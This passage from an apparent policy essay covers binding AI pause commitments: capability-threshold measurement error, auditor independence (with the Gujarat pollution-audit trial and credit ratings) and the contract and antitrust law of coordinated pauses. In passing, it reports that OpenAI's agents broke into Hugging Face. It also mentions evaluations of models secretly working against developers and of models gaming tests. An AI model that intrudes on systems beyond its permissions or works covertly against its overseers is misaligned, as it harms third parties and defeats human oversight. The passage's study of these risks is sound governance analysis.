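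Under a stop condition, the attester can't truthfully sign that the model has reached 155, or that it hasn't. It should sign the estimate and the interval, and state that it cannot rule out a score of 155. The contract should already say whether that is enough to stop Lab B. One way to decide is to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Call the harm from missing a real danger H and the cost of a needless stop C. Stopping does less harm on average when

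0.35 × H > 0.65 × C, or H > 1.9 × C.

So Lab B should stop if missing the danger would be at least about twice as bad as stopping unnecessarily. That condition is easily met if the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it may not be if crossing the threshold only means that Lab B should have begun some security work a month earlier.

Suppose instead that 155 is a release condition, and Lab B may offer the model to the public once an attester signs that its score is below 155. The attester should refuse to sign, because there is a one in three chance that the statement is false. Lab B can ask for more testing, but this gets expensive, because the width of the interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of test tasks. If the best estimate stayed at 154.0, reducing the distance from it to the top of the interval from 4.4 points to 1 point would take about nineteen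 times as many tasks. Lab B might do better to strengthen its safeguards and apply under a different condition.

The rule also determines who benefits from an imprecise measurement. If Lab B must stop whenever the top of the interval reaches 155, it has a good reason to give the attester more data. If it must stop only when the bottom reaches 155, it benefits from a wide interval, which it can get by making testing difficult.

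### Margins, several measures, judgements and expiry dates

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, as Karnofsky suggested. It has to cover both the measurement error and the progress a lab could make before the next test. On Epoch's figures, the error is about 4.4 points, and a quarter's progress at 14 points a year is 3.5. If the labs think the danger begins at 155, they should therefore stop at a best estimate of about 147. (A contract that uses the top of the interval has already allowed for the error and needs only the 3.5 points.)

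The full margin equals almost seven months of progress, and a lab that stops at 147 will probably still be safe. A margin therefore helps a shared auditor or a public authority, because one noisy test or a few weeks of official procedure is less likely to be disastrous. But it also makes it harder to persuade labs to bind themselves to stopping, since few companies will put up billions of dollars to guarantee a stop that comes seven months early. People who want the developer to decide will also say, correctly, that many stops inside the margin are unnecessary.

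Using several measures resolves much of the dispute over perplexity, provided that any one of them can trigger the promise. Of the same four OpenAI models, a rule triggered by a loss below 0.89 or an index above 140 would have covered o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, while a rule requiring both would have covered none. Under the first rule, a lab that shifted its effort to reinforcement learning would gain little, because its index would rise.

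Using several measures, any one of which can trigger action, produces more false alarms. If each of three measures wrongly crosses its threshold 10 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so 27 percent of the time. Some useful measures also require access to a company's internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. A panel gains most from using several measures, since its members need different methods anyway. A single auditor would have to do all the extra work itself, and METR already struggles to hire.

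A written judgement can reflect evidence that no score captures. It suits a public authority, which would have to defend its reasons in court anyway, and a panel, whose members can publish dissents. Defenders of developer discretion can also welcome it, although it undercuts their claim that only a developer can weigh unclear evidence. It makes a single shared auditor more powerful and therefore harder for the labs to accept. It fits worst with locking in the action, because the whole bond then depends on somebody's opinion, even though a bank will pay on a signed judgement as readily as on a signed number.

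The parties could combine a numerical trigger with the attester's judgement. When a score crosses the margin, the attester would have, say, 30 days to sign a reasoned judgement, and the lab would stop if the attester missed that deadline. This would prevent endless delay while still letting the attester overrule the score. The attester would also need the right to begin a review when no score had crossed the margin, or a lab could avoid review by keeping its scores just below it. This looks more workable than a number or an open-ended judgement alone, though no developer has tried it.

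Expiry dates guard against outdated results and tests. A release attestation should name the model it covers and lapse after a few months, because better tools can make even an unchanged model more capable. At the rate METR reports, time horizons roughly triple in six months. A stop should not lapse with time, or Lab B could wait for it to end. The test should expire when the best models approach its maximum score.

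Expiry dates for tests address one of the developers' better complaints, that promises tied to old tests force them to act for no good reason. They are also a reason to let an agency replace tests by regulation rather than fix a number in a statute. However, they give small auditors even more work. They also weaken a locked-in promise, because each new test gives Lab B a chance to bargain over the replacement when it already has a good idea of how its next model will score. The contract could prevent this by letting the attesters choose the replacement without Lab B's consent, but Lab B would then be pledging its money on a test it had never seen.

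## Whether an evaluator that depends on the developer can be trusted to sign

The less precise a measurement is, the more the result depends on which evaluator signs it, and at present the developer usually chooses the evaluator. The developer may also pay the evaluator, decide what it can see, cut passages from its report, and choose whether to invite it back.

A developer can put pressure on an evaluator through access as well as money. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it could not have studied Anthropic's pace of research without an invitation, and a company that dislikes one study can decline the next. Losing access may be worse than losing a client for a nonprofit that exists to find out what happens inside AI companies.

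So far developers have had little reason to put much pressure on evaluators, because evaluators have only written reports. Anthropic gave METR access again after METR had criticised its evidence, which speaks well of both, but the criticism caused Anthropic only some embarrassment and did not delay its training. Suppose Lab B pays its attester $10 million a year and would gain $2 billion by continuing to train when its commitment requires it to stop (both figures are invented). It could offer the attester ten years' fees in advance for only 5 percent of that gain.

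Whether an attester signs is also easier to influence than the content of a long report. If the threshold is 2, an attester whose best estimate is 2.02 could get 1.98 without lying, by using a slightly different but defensible method.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on this problem comes from pollution control, so it applies to AI only by analogy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme there had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator.

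Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The scheme's formal safeguards already barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

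The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

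The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare honesty under the two systems.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

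Average pollution at the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the drop came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases, so honest audits gave mainly the worst polluters a reason to change. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant was only slightly over.

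Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The trial also lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

### What would carry over to AI

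Random assignment and payment from a pool would be easy to copy, but the repeat checks would not be. In Gujarat, the engineers usually returned about ten days after the auditor and measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same technology. Repeating METR's study would take months, and because its estimate depended so heavily on the method, a second honest team might well get a different answer. A mismatch therefore wouldn't show that the first team had cheated, and bonuses for accuracy would reward attesters for agreeing with whoever checked them.

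Plain benchmark scores are an exception, because an attester can rerun them. But an attester of AI evaluations would also sign very few statements. In Gujarat, engineers repeated 20 percent of readings, so an auditor who falsified twenty had a 99 percent chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8²⁰). At the same rate, an attester who signed four false statements a year about Lab B would have only a 59 percent chance of having one checked (1 − 0.8⁴). Patterns would also be harder to see. The researchers in Gujarat could see readings piling up just under the limit because they had hundreds of them, but four statements a year couldn't distinguish a lenient attester from a lab that really was just under the threshold.

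Random assignment also works better with more evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, while AI has a handful of evaluators, several of which specialise in different things. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where they need a long time to understand a client. Such longer assignments would suit AI.

Auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, so they may be more honest even when the client pays. This is a reason to trust METR, whose standing depends on people believing it. However, credit rating was also a concentrated market, and agencies still inflated some ratings for the issuers who paid them.

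### Credit ratings before 2008

Three agencies dominated bond ratings before the financial crisis, and the companies selling the bonds paid for the ratings. The American commission that investigated the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of those ratings were honest mistakes, since many people with no fees at stake also misjudged the housing market.

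Duflo and colleagues cite two comparisons that come closer to isolating the bias. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with new business, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose.

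Both comparisons suggest that commercial pressure affected ratings at well-known firms with reputations to protect. The first also suggests a simple precaution for AI evaluation, which is to let staff who never negotiate with the developer decide whether to sign.

### How much assurance a binding signature needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define such auditing as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep, secure access to information that isn't public. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

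- At level 1, the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and looks at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend this soon for the leading developers.
- At level 3, the auditor takes still less for granted, but the necessary technology and organisation don't exist yet.
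- At level 4, also not yet feasible, the auditor can rule out any deception large enough to matter.

A developer that stands to lose billions has a reason to deceive, so ideally every binding attestation would be at level 4. Nobody can provide that, but the assurance needed depends on what the attester is signing. A statement that a danger exists needs less, because a lab rarely invents evidence against itself, although Lab C might do so to halt its rivals. A statement that no danger exists, or that safeguards are adequate, is only as reliable as the attester's confidence that it has seen everything. If Lab B leaves one strong model off the list it hands over, a signed statement that its pace is below 2.0 may be false even though every calculation is correct.

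Level 2 therefore looks like the minimum for a signature that lets a lab continue or resume, though level 1 may sometimes be enough for a signature that stops a lab. The signed text should state the level, so that nobody mistakes "we found nothing in what we saw" for proof.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. The science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is young, developers don't make standardised claims that anyone can cleanly check, and a good score may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that test. She thinks nobody can develop safety standards while relying on judgements whose basis is hidden. Brundage and colleagues reply in effect that transparency can't be enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

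Both points seem partly right. But an evaluator's dependence on the developer does the most harm when the evidence must stay secret and the method is unsettled, because outsiders then have no way to notice a biased judgement.

### What embedded evaluators have been able to do so far

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day, and OpenAI soon promised assessors "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports.

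Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are much closer to the pledge. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings and may redact only narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction went too far. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stay off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but is willing to share it when the need is strong enough.

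Most other evaluators have less freedom:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Its findings, without approval, after narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | What Anthropic approves |
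| Apollo, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers; six people for four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Lessons and findings, though it writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

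METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's evaluators have no access to its internal Slack messages and can talk only to certain staff. He adds that none of them is checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. An attester would have to make that check before signing that Lab B had stopped training.

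Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is tolerable for a report, but an attester may have to act on an employee's warning even if the company would never confirm it. A binding contract should let the attester base its signature on confidential conversations without publishing them.

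Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but says the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank can't replace them. In about ten days, Anthropic went from seeking strict control to giving up its veto over METR. Unless a contract prevents it, a developer could reverse such a concession just as quickly.

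### Evaluators' own rules about money and publication

METR refuses developers' money. It also keeps its team inside Anthropic separate from the rest of its staff, so METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's material. In October METR asked developers to allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. The labs and evaluators were discussing whether lab employees should watch embedded teams at work, which would make private interviews difficult. They also discussed barring evaluators from working at two labs at once, which would rule out a shared auditor unless it had a separate team at each lab.

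Before the October agreement, METR worked on worse terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This is mildly reassuring, but an unused veto can still influence what reviewers write, and a developer might be more tempted to use one if the report could stop a training run.

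Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, while also saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own money. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fees, but the two companies run a business group together, which gives Accenture another reason to keep Anthropic happy.

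The prospect of being bought by a developer could create an even stronger conflict of interest. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, The Information reported, and Goodfire turned the company down. An evaluator hoping for such an offer would have a far bigger incentive to please the developer than any annual fee could provide.

Secret funding is worse than open funding, because readers can't allow for it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored no more than 2 percent. Epoch AI, which made the test, revealed only afterwards that OpenAI had funded it. Their contract had barred Epoch from saying so earlier, and most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*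 reports that OpenAI had also seen many of the problems and solutions, under a verbal promise not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score but could not vouch for it until Epoch had tested the model on problems it had kept back. Nobody showed that the result was wrong, but an attester bound by such a contract could not disclose the main reason to doubt its signature.

### What each remedy would cost

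| Remedy | Cost to the developer | Cost to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | It pays whether or not it likes the result | It has to satisfy whoever runs the pool |
| Random assignment | It must open its systems to an evaluator it may distrust | It has to learn how an unfamiliar company works |
| Fixed terms | It can't replace a slow or unreasonable evaluator | It gives up other work for years |
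| Right to publish a refusal to sign | Embarrassment, and questions from investors and regulators | It may get no further invitations |
| Liability for false attestation | Higher fees, to cover the evaluator's insurance | One lawsuit could ruin it |

The right to publish a refusal is the cheapest safeguard and the easiest to adopt now. Without it, Lab B could quietly drop an attester that would not sign and try others until one agreed. The announcement needn't reveal any evidence; "We were asked to sign on 20 August and declined" would be enough to warn the next attester and the other two labs. However, an evaluator needs courage to use this right, because the developer still decides whom to invite next year.

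Pooled funding removes the direct reward for leniency, and the money seems to be available. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). If Anthropic's share went into a common pool instead, the pool would receive $200 million a year, twice what the draft Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI. But if the labs ran the pool, evaluators would face pressure from three companies instead of one, so somebody else should control the payments. A developer could also still offer an evaluator's staff well-paid jobs later. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, though these would make it harder for evaluators to recruit.

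Fixed terms protect an attester from dismissal, but Gujarat's experience suggests they are not enough on their own. Its three-year limit on auditors' terms did little good, probably because an auditor known for leniency could always find another plant to audit. Similarly, an attester serving a single term at Lab A might go easy on it to attract Labs B and C. Random assignment would remove that incentive, but there are so few evaluators that it might have to wait, or start with rerunning benchmark scores, which more organisations could do.

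Liability is the hardest remedy to get right. It should cover only knowingly false statements and perhaps gross carelessness, since honest evaluators can disagree as widely as METR's estimates did. Brundage and colleagues likewise want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. They also propose a nonprofit that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the body that has supervised American company auditors since 2002. Withdrawing accreditation would hurt a dishonest evaluator without exposing honest ones to ruinous lawsuits.

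How large the penalty for a false signature must be depends on the other remedies. Suppose a false signature would keep the attester's contract with Lab B, worth $10 million a year, going for five more years, and a repeat check would expose it 20 percent of the time. The attester would gain $50 million by lying, so the penalty must exceed $50 million / 0.2, or $250 million. That is more than three times what METR's donors committed in six months, and no small nonprofit could pay it. If the attester instead served a fixed term and a pool paid it the same amount whatever it signed, it would gain no fees by lying. The penalty would then only have to outweigh favours such as a future job or a bribe, which would still be tempting with $2 billion at stake.

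## Whether developers can be held to the action and may lawfully agree to it

An honest signature achieves nothing if Lab B ignores it, and Lab B has more reason to ignore it while its rivals are still training. The best-known pledge to stop therefore depends on what rivals do. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic imagined systems that let developers verify that others had stopped. If such systems existed, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but did not propose answers.

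Economists call a firm promise of this kind an assurance contract. It binds nobody until enough people have joined. Many crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target.

### When joining makes sense

Suppose, with invented figures, that each lab that stops reduces the danger by an amount worth $2 billion to every lab, itself included. Stopping also costs that lab $4 billion in lost sales and position. Compared with a world in which everyone keeps training, the labs gain or lose the following amounts, in billions of dollars:

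| Who stops | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Lab A | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Labs A and B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three, while Lab D keeps training | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Lab A is $2 billion better off training, whatever the other two do. The same is true of Labs B and C, so all three train and get nothing, although each would get $2 billion if they all stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied this reasoning to the AI industry in July, after more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development.

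An assurance contract that needs all three signatures prevents Lab A from getting $4 billion by staying out. If Labs B and C have signed, Lab A gets $2 billion if it signs and nothing if it refuses, because its refusal cancels the deal. If either of the others refuses, Lab A's signature costs it nothing.

This gets labs to sign the contract but doesn't stop them from breaking it, because Lab A can still turn its $2 billion into $4 billion by training in secret.

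Lab D never joined the deal and may build the dangerous model even if the other three labs stop. The last row therefore assumes that each stop is worth only $0.5 billion to each lab while Lab D is training, which would make signing a mistake for the three labs. They could make Lab D's signature a condition too, but Lab D could then keep everyone training by refusing to sign. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has this defect. It takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, never have.

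Lab D does less harm if it is far behind. On these figures, the three labs still gain if each pause is worth more than about $1.3 billion to each lab, which may well be true if Lab D is a year behind and the pause lasts three months. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader sometimes pauses while the laggard sprints. In that model, the laggard stops sprinting if it fears a catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips. If that's right, the labs might do better to show Lab D their evidence of danger than to lobby for export controls.

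### Whether Anthropic's pledge could ever come due

Anthropic arguably promised to act only in circumstances that will never arise. It wants several well-resourced labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions, and it concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that Anthropic never mentioned China, and he thinks a global pause is out of reach without it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a share listing only days earlier. By 30 November Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he still wanted to slow down and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

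Anthropic answers that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish little else. In the table, Lab A loses $2 billion by stopping alone, and each rival gains the same amount. This is a good argument against a long lone pause but a weaker argument against a short one. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic later delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else.

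The answer also doesn't explain why the pledge is so vague. "We expect that we would" is a forecast, and "at or near the frontier" might cover three companies or ten. Anthropic could instead name its rivals, list what each must stop doing, and leave a signed undertaking with a law firm for them to match. If any refused, everyone would know which ones. A signed undertaking would also give a court something to enforce.

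### What a court would order

Suppose the three labs have a binding contract, Lab B is still training after 3 May, and Labs A and C want a judge to stop it. Such an order is hard to get in the United States, because courts there usually prefer to award money. Under section 359 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American law that many judges follow, a court will not order a party to perform if money would adequately protect the other side. Labs A and C could reasonably reply that nobody can put a price on a lost lead or a higher risk of catastrophe.

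The commitments would also need precise wording. Section 3390 of California's Civil Code bars courts from ordering a party to perform an agreement that is too uncertain to make "the precise act which is to be done" clear. A promise to "pause development" could easily fail that test. The three labs' promise not to train any model that uses more computing power than their largest existing one is much more likely to pass.

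Judges are reluctant to make orders that would require them to supervise a business. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest court for English cases, refused to make a company keep a loss-making supermarket open, though its lease required it to. An order not to train a model needs less supervision, especially if embedded evaluators can report whether Lab B is obeying. A large sum at stake doesn't necessarily prevent a court from enforcing a commitment. In *IBP* (2001), a Delaware court applying New York law made Tyson Foods complete a multibillion-dollar takeover that it had tried to abandon.

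Time is a bigger problem, since a trial would take far longer than the stop. Labs A and C would need a preliminary injunction, and in federal court Rule 65(c) generally requires them to provide security for Lab B's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. If stopping costs Lab B $200 million a week, the security for ten weeks could approach $2 billion. The labs could agree on a much smaller figure in their contract, though a judge might not accept it.

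If the judge awards only money, Labs A and C normally get what they lost, and they must prove the amount with reasonable certainty. Members of the public who bore the extra risk get nothing. Taking away Lab B's gain would deter it better. In *Kansas v. Nebraska* (2015), the US Supreme Court made Nebraska pay for Kansas's losses and also give up part of what it had gained by using more river water than an interstate agreement allowed. But Nebraska had to give up only $1.8 million of its gain, and courts seldom grant this remedy.

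### Why an oversized penalty may be void

The labs could avoid arguing about losses by fixing the sum in advance, as a bond does. But American courts judge such a sum by the harm the other side could expect to suffer, whereas a bond of $2.5 billion is based on Lab B's expected gain and its chance of getting caught.

Under section 1671(b) of California's Civil Code, courts enforce a fixed sum in a business contract unless the party challenging it proves that it was unreasonable when the parties agreed to it. However, the state's Supreme Court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that a sum is an unenforceable penalty if it has no reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated. Under section 356 of the Restatement, courts should likewise not enforce a bond beyond the actual loss. Lab B could therefore sue to recover the excess even after its bank had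 paid.

English law is more willing to enforce an agreed sum for breaking a promise. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* and *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum was out of all proportion to any legitimate interest in having the promise kept. It upheld an £85 charge on a driver who had overstayed in a free car park, although the car park's operator had lost nothing. The labs have an obvious legitimate interest in everyone stopping together, so they might do well to choose English law to govern their agreement.

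The labs could also make the weekly forfeit a fee for permission to train during a stop. Training would then no longer breach the contract, so the rule against penalties might not apply, but the labs would no longer be promising to stop.

### Who can sue, and who can change the promise

Labs A and C can sue because they signed the contract, but they may not want to, since by June all three labs might regret the stop and quietly agree to end it. Section 1559 of California's Civil Code lets an outsider enforce a contract made expressly for its benefit, but only until the parties rescind it. Since *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the outsider must also show that a motivating purpose of the contract was to benefit the outsider. An ordinary member of the public would struggle to meet that test. The labs could solve this by making the attester, or the fund that would receive the bond, a full party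 to the contract whose consent they need for any change.

If each lab has a contract only with a shared auditor, Labs A and C can't sue Lab B unless the contracts give them that right. The auditor can sue, but it loses no money when Lab B trains in breach of its contract, so it would need an injunction or a sum agreed in advance.

Published safety policies are much weaker than any of these contracts, because the company usually receives no promise in return and reserves the right to rewrite the policy. *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a California Supreme Court case about employment, is an unfavorable precedent for anyone relying on such a policy. Pacific Bell had told its managers that they would have job security unless a change materially harmed its business plan. It later ended the policy without showing that such a change had happened. The court allowed this because a company may end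 an indefinite policy of this kind after a reasonable time, with reasonable notice, if it doesn't interfere with vested benefits. On that reasoning, an Anthropic employee who had relied on the company's old promise to stop unilaterally would probably have had no claim when Anthropic withdrew it.

The fines in California's SB 53 add some force, but a developer may change its published framework if it releases the new version and a justification within 30 days. A binding contract should at least forbid changes once a quarter's measurements have begun.

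### Why a pause can look like a cartel

Making the contract firmer also makes it riskier under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and these normally include agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement by competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

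The labs might still lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Labs that claimed racing to build AI is too dangerous would be making a similar argument. Felstead allows that a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by an evaluation, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who have bought nothing from the labs.

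The antitrust risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. If each decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. An agreement to pause signed by all of them carries the most risk. Felstead considers separate contracts with one auditor more defensible, but a failed test at Lab B would still cut the output of Labs A and C. Courts have found a conspiracy despite separate contracts before. Apple signed individual deals with five book publishers, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that it had organised a conspiracy among them to raise e-book prices. The auditor's contracts would be easier to attack in one respect, because each would explicitly require the lab to stop when a competitor fails.

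Felstead's most awkward point is that the features that make a pause effective (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defecting) also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. Plaintiffs in cartel cases often have to infer an agreement from indirect evidence, but here they could read the deadlines in the contract. The labs could rely on a vague understanding instead, but a lab could break that more easily.

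Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* suggests safer wording, in which labs invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own development timeline. That is probably good legal advice, but an agreement worded this way would not commit the labs to a pause. The law firm also notes that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers only partial protection. The act guarantees that joint research ventures will be judged under the rule of reason, but its definition of a venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research, and restricting that research is the purpose of a pause.

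### The lawsuit and the requests for a waiver

In September, Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and would need government support, possibly including an antitrust waiver. Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages.

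According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They present the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one as evidence of intent. The case looks weak to the extent that it depends on executives separately endorsing an idea, because the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone does not suggest an agreement. But OpenAI has confirmed that it spent several weeks working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If a company can be sued for announcing a conditional pledge, its lawyers will prefer vague ones, which may partly explain Anthropic's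 wording.

Federal agencies have given the labs little guidance on working together. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They opened an inquiry into possible replacements on 23 February 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). Comments closed in May, and the agencies had issued no new guidelines when AI Central published *The "Safety" Cartel* in July.

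The labs could also ask for a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan. *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026) reports that the department relaunched these letters in July and a month later withdrew one it had issued in 1987. A lab halfway through a pause would worry that the department might withdraw its letter too.

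Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust waiver. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered the labs a meeting but said in September that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

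Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, argues that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. His argument is convincing for sharing information about attacks or flaws in models, which resembles the cybersecurity sharing that the agencies approved in 2014, but much less convincing for an agreement to stop training.

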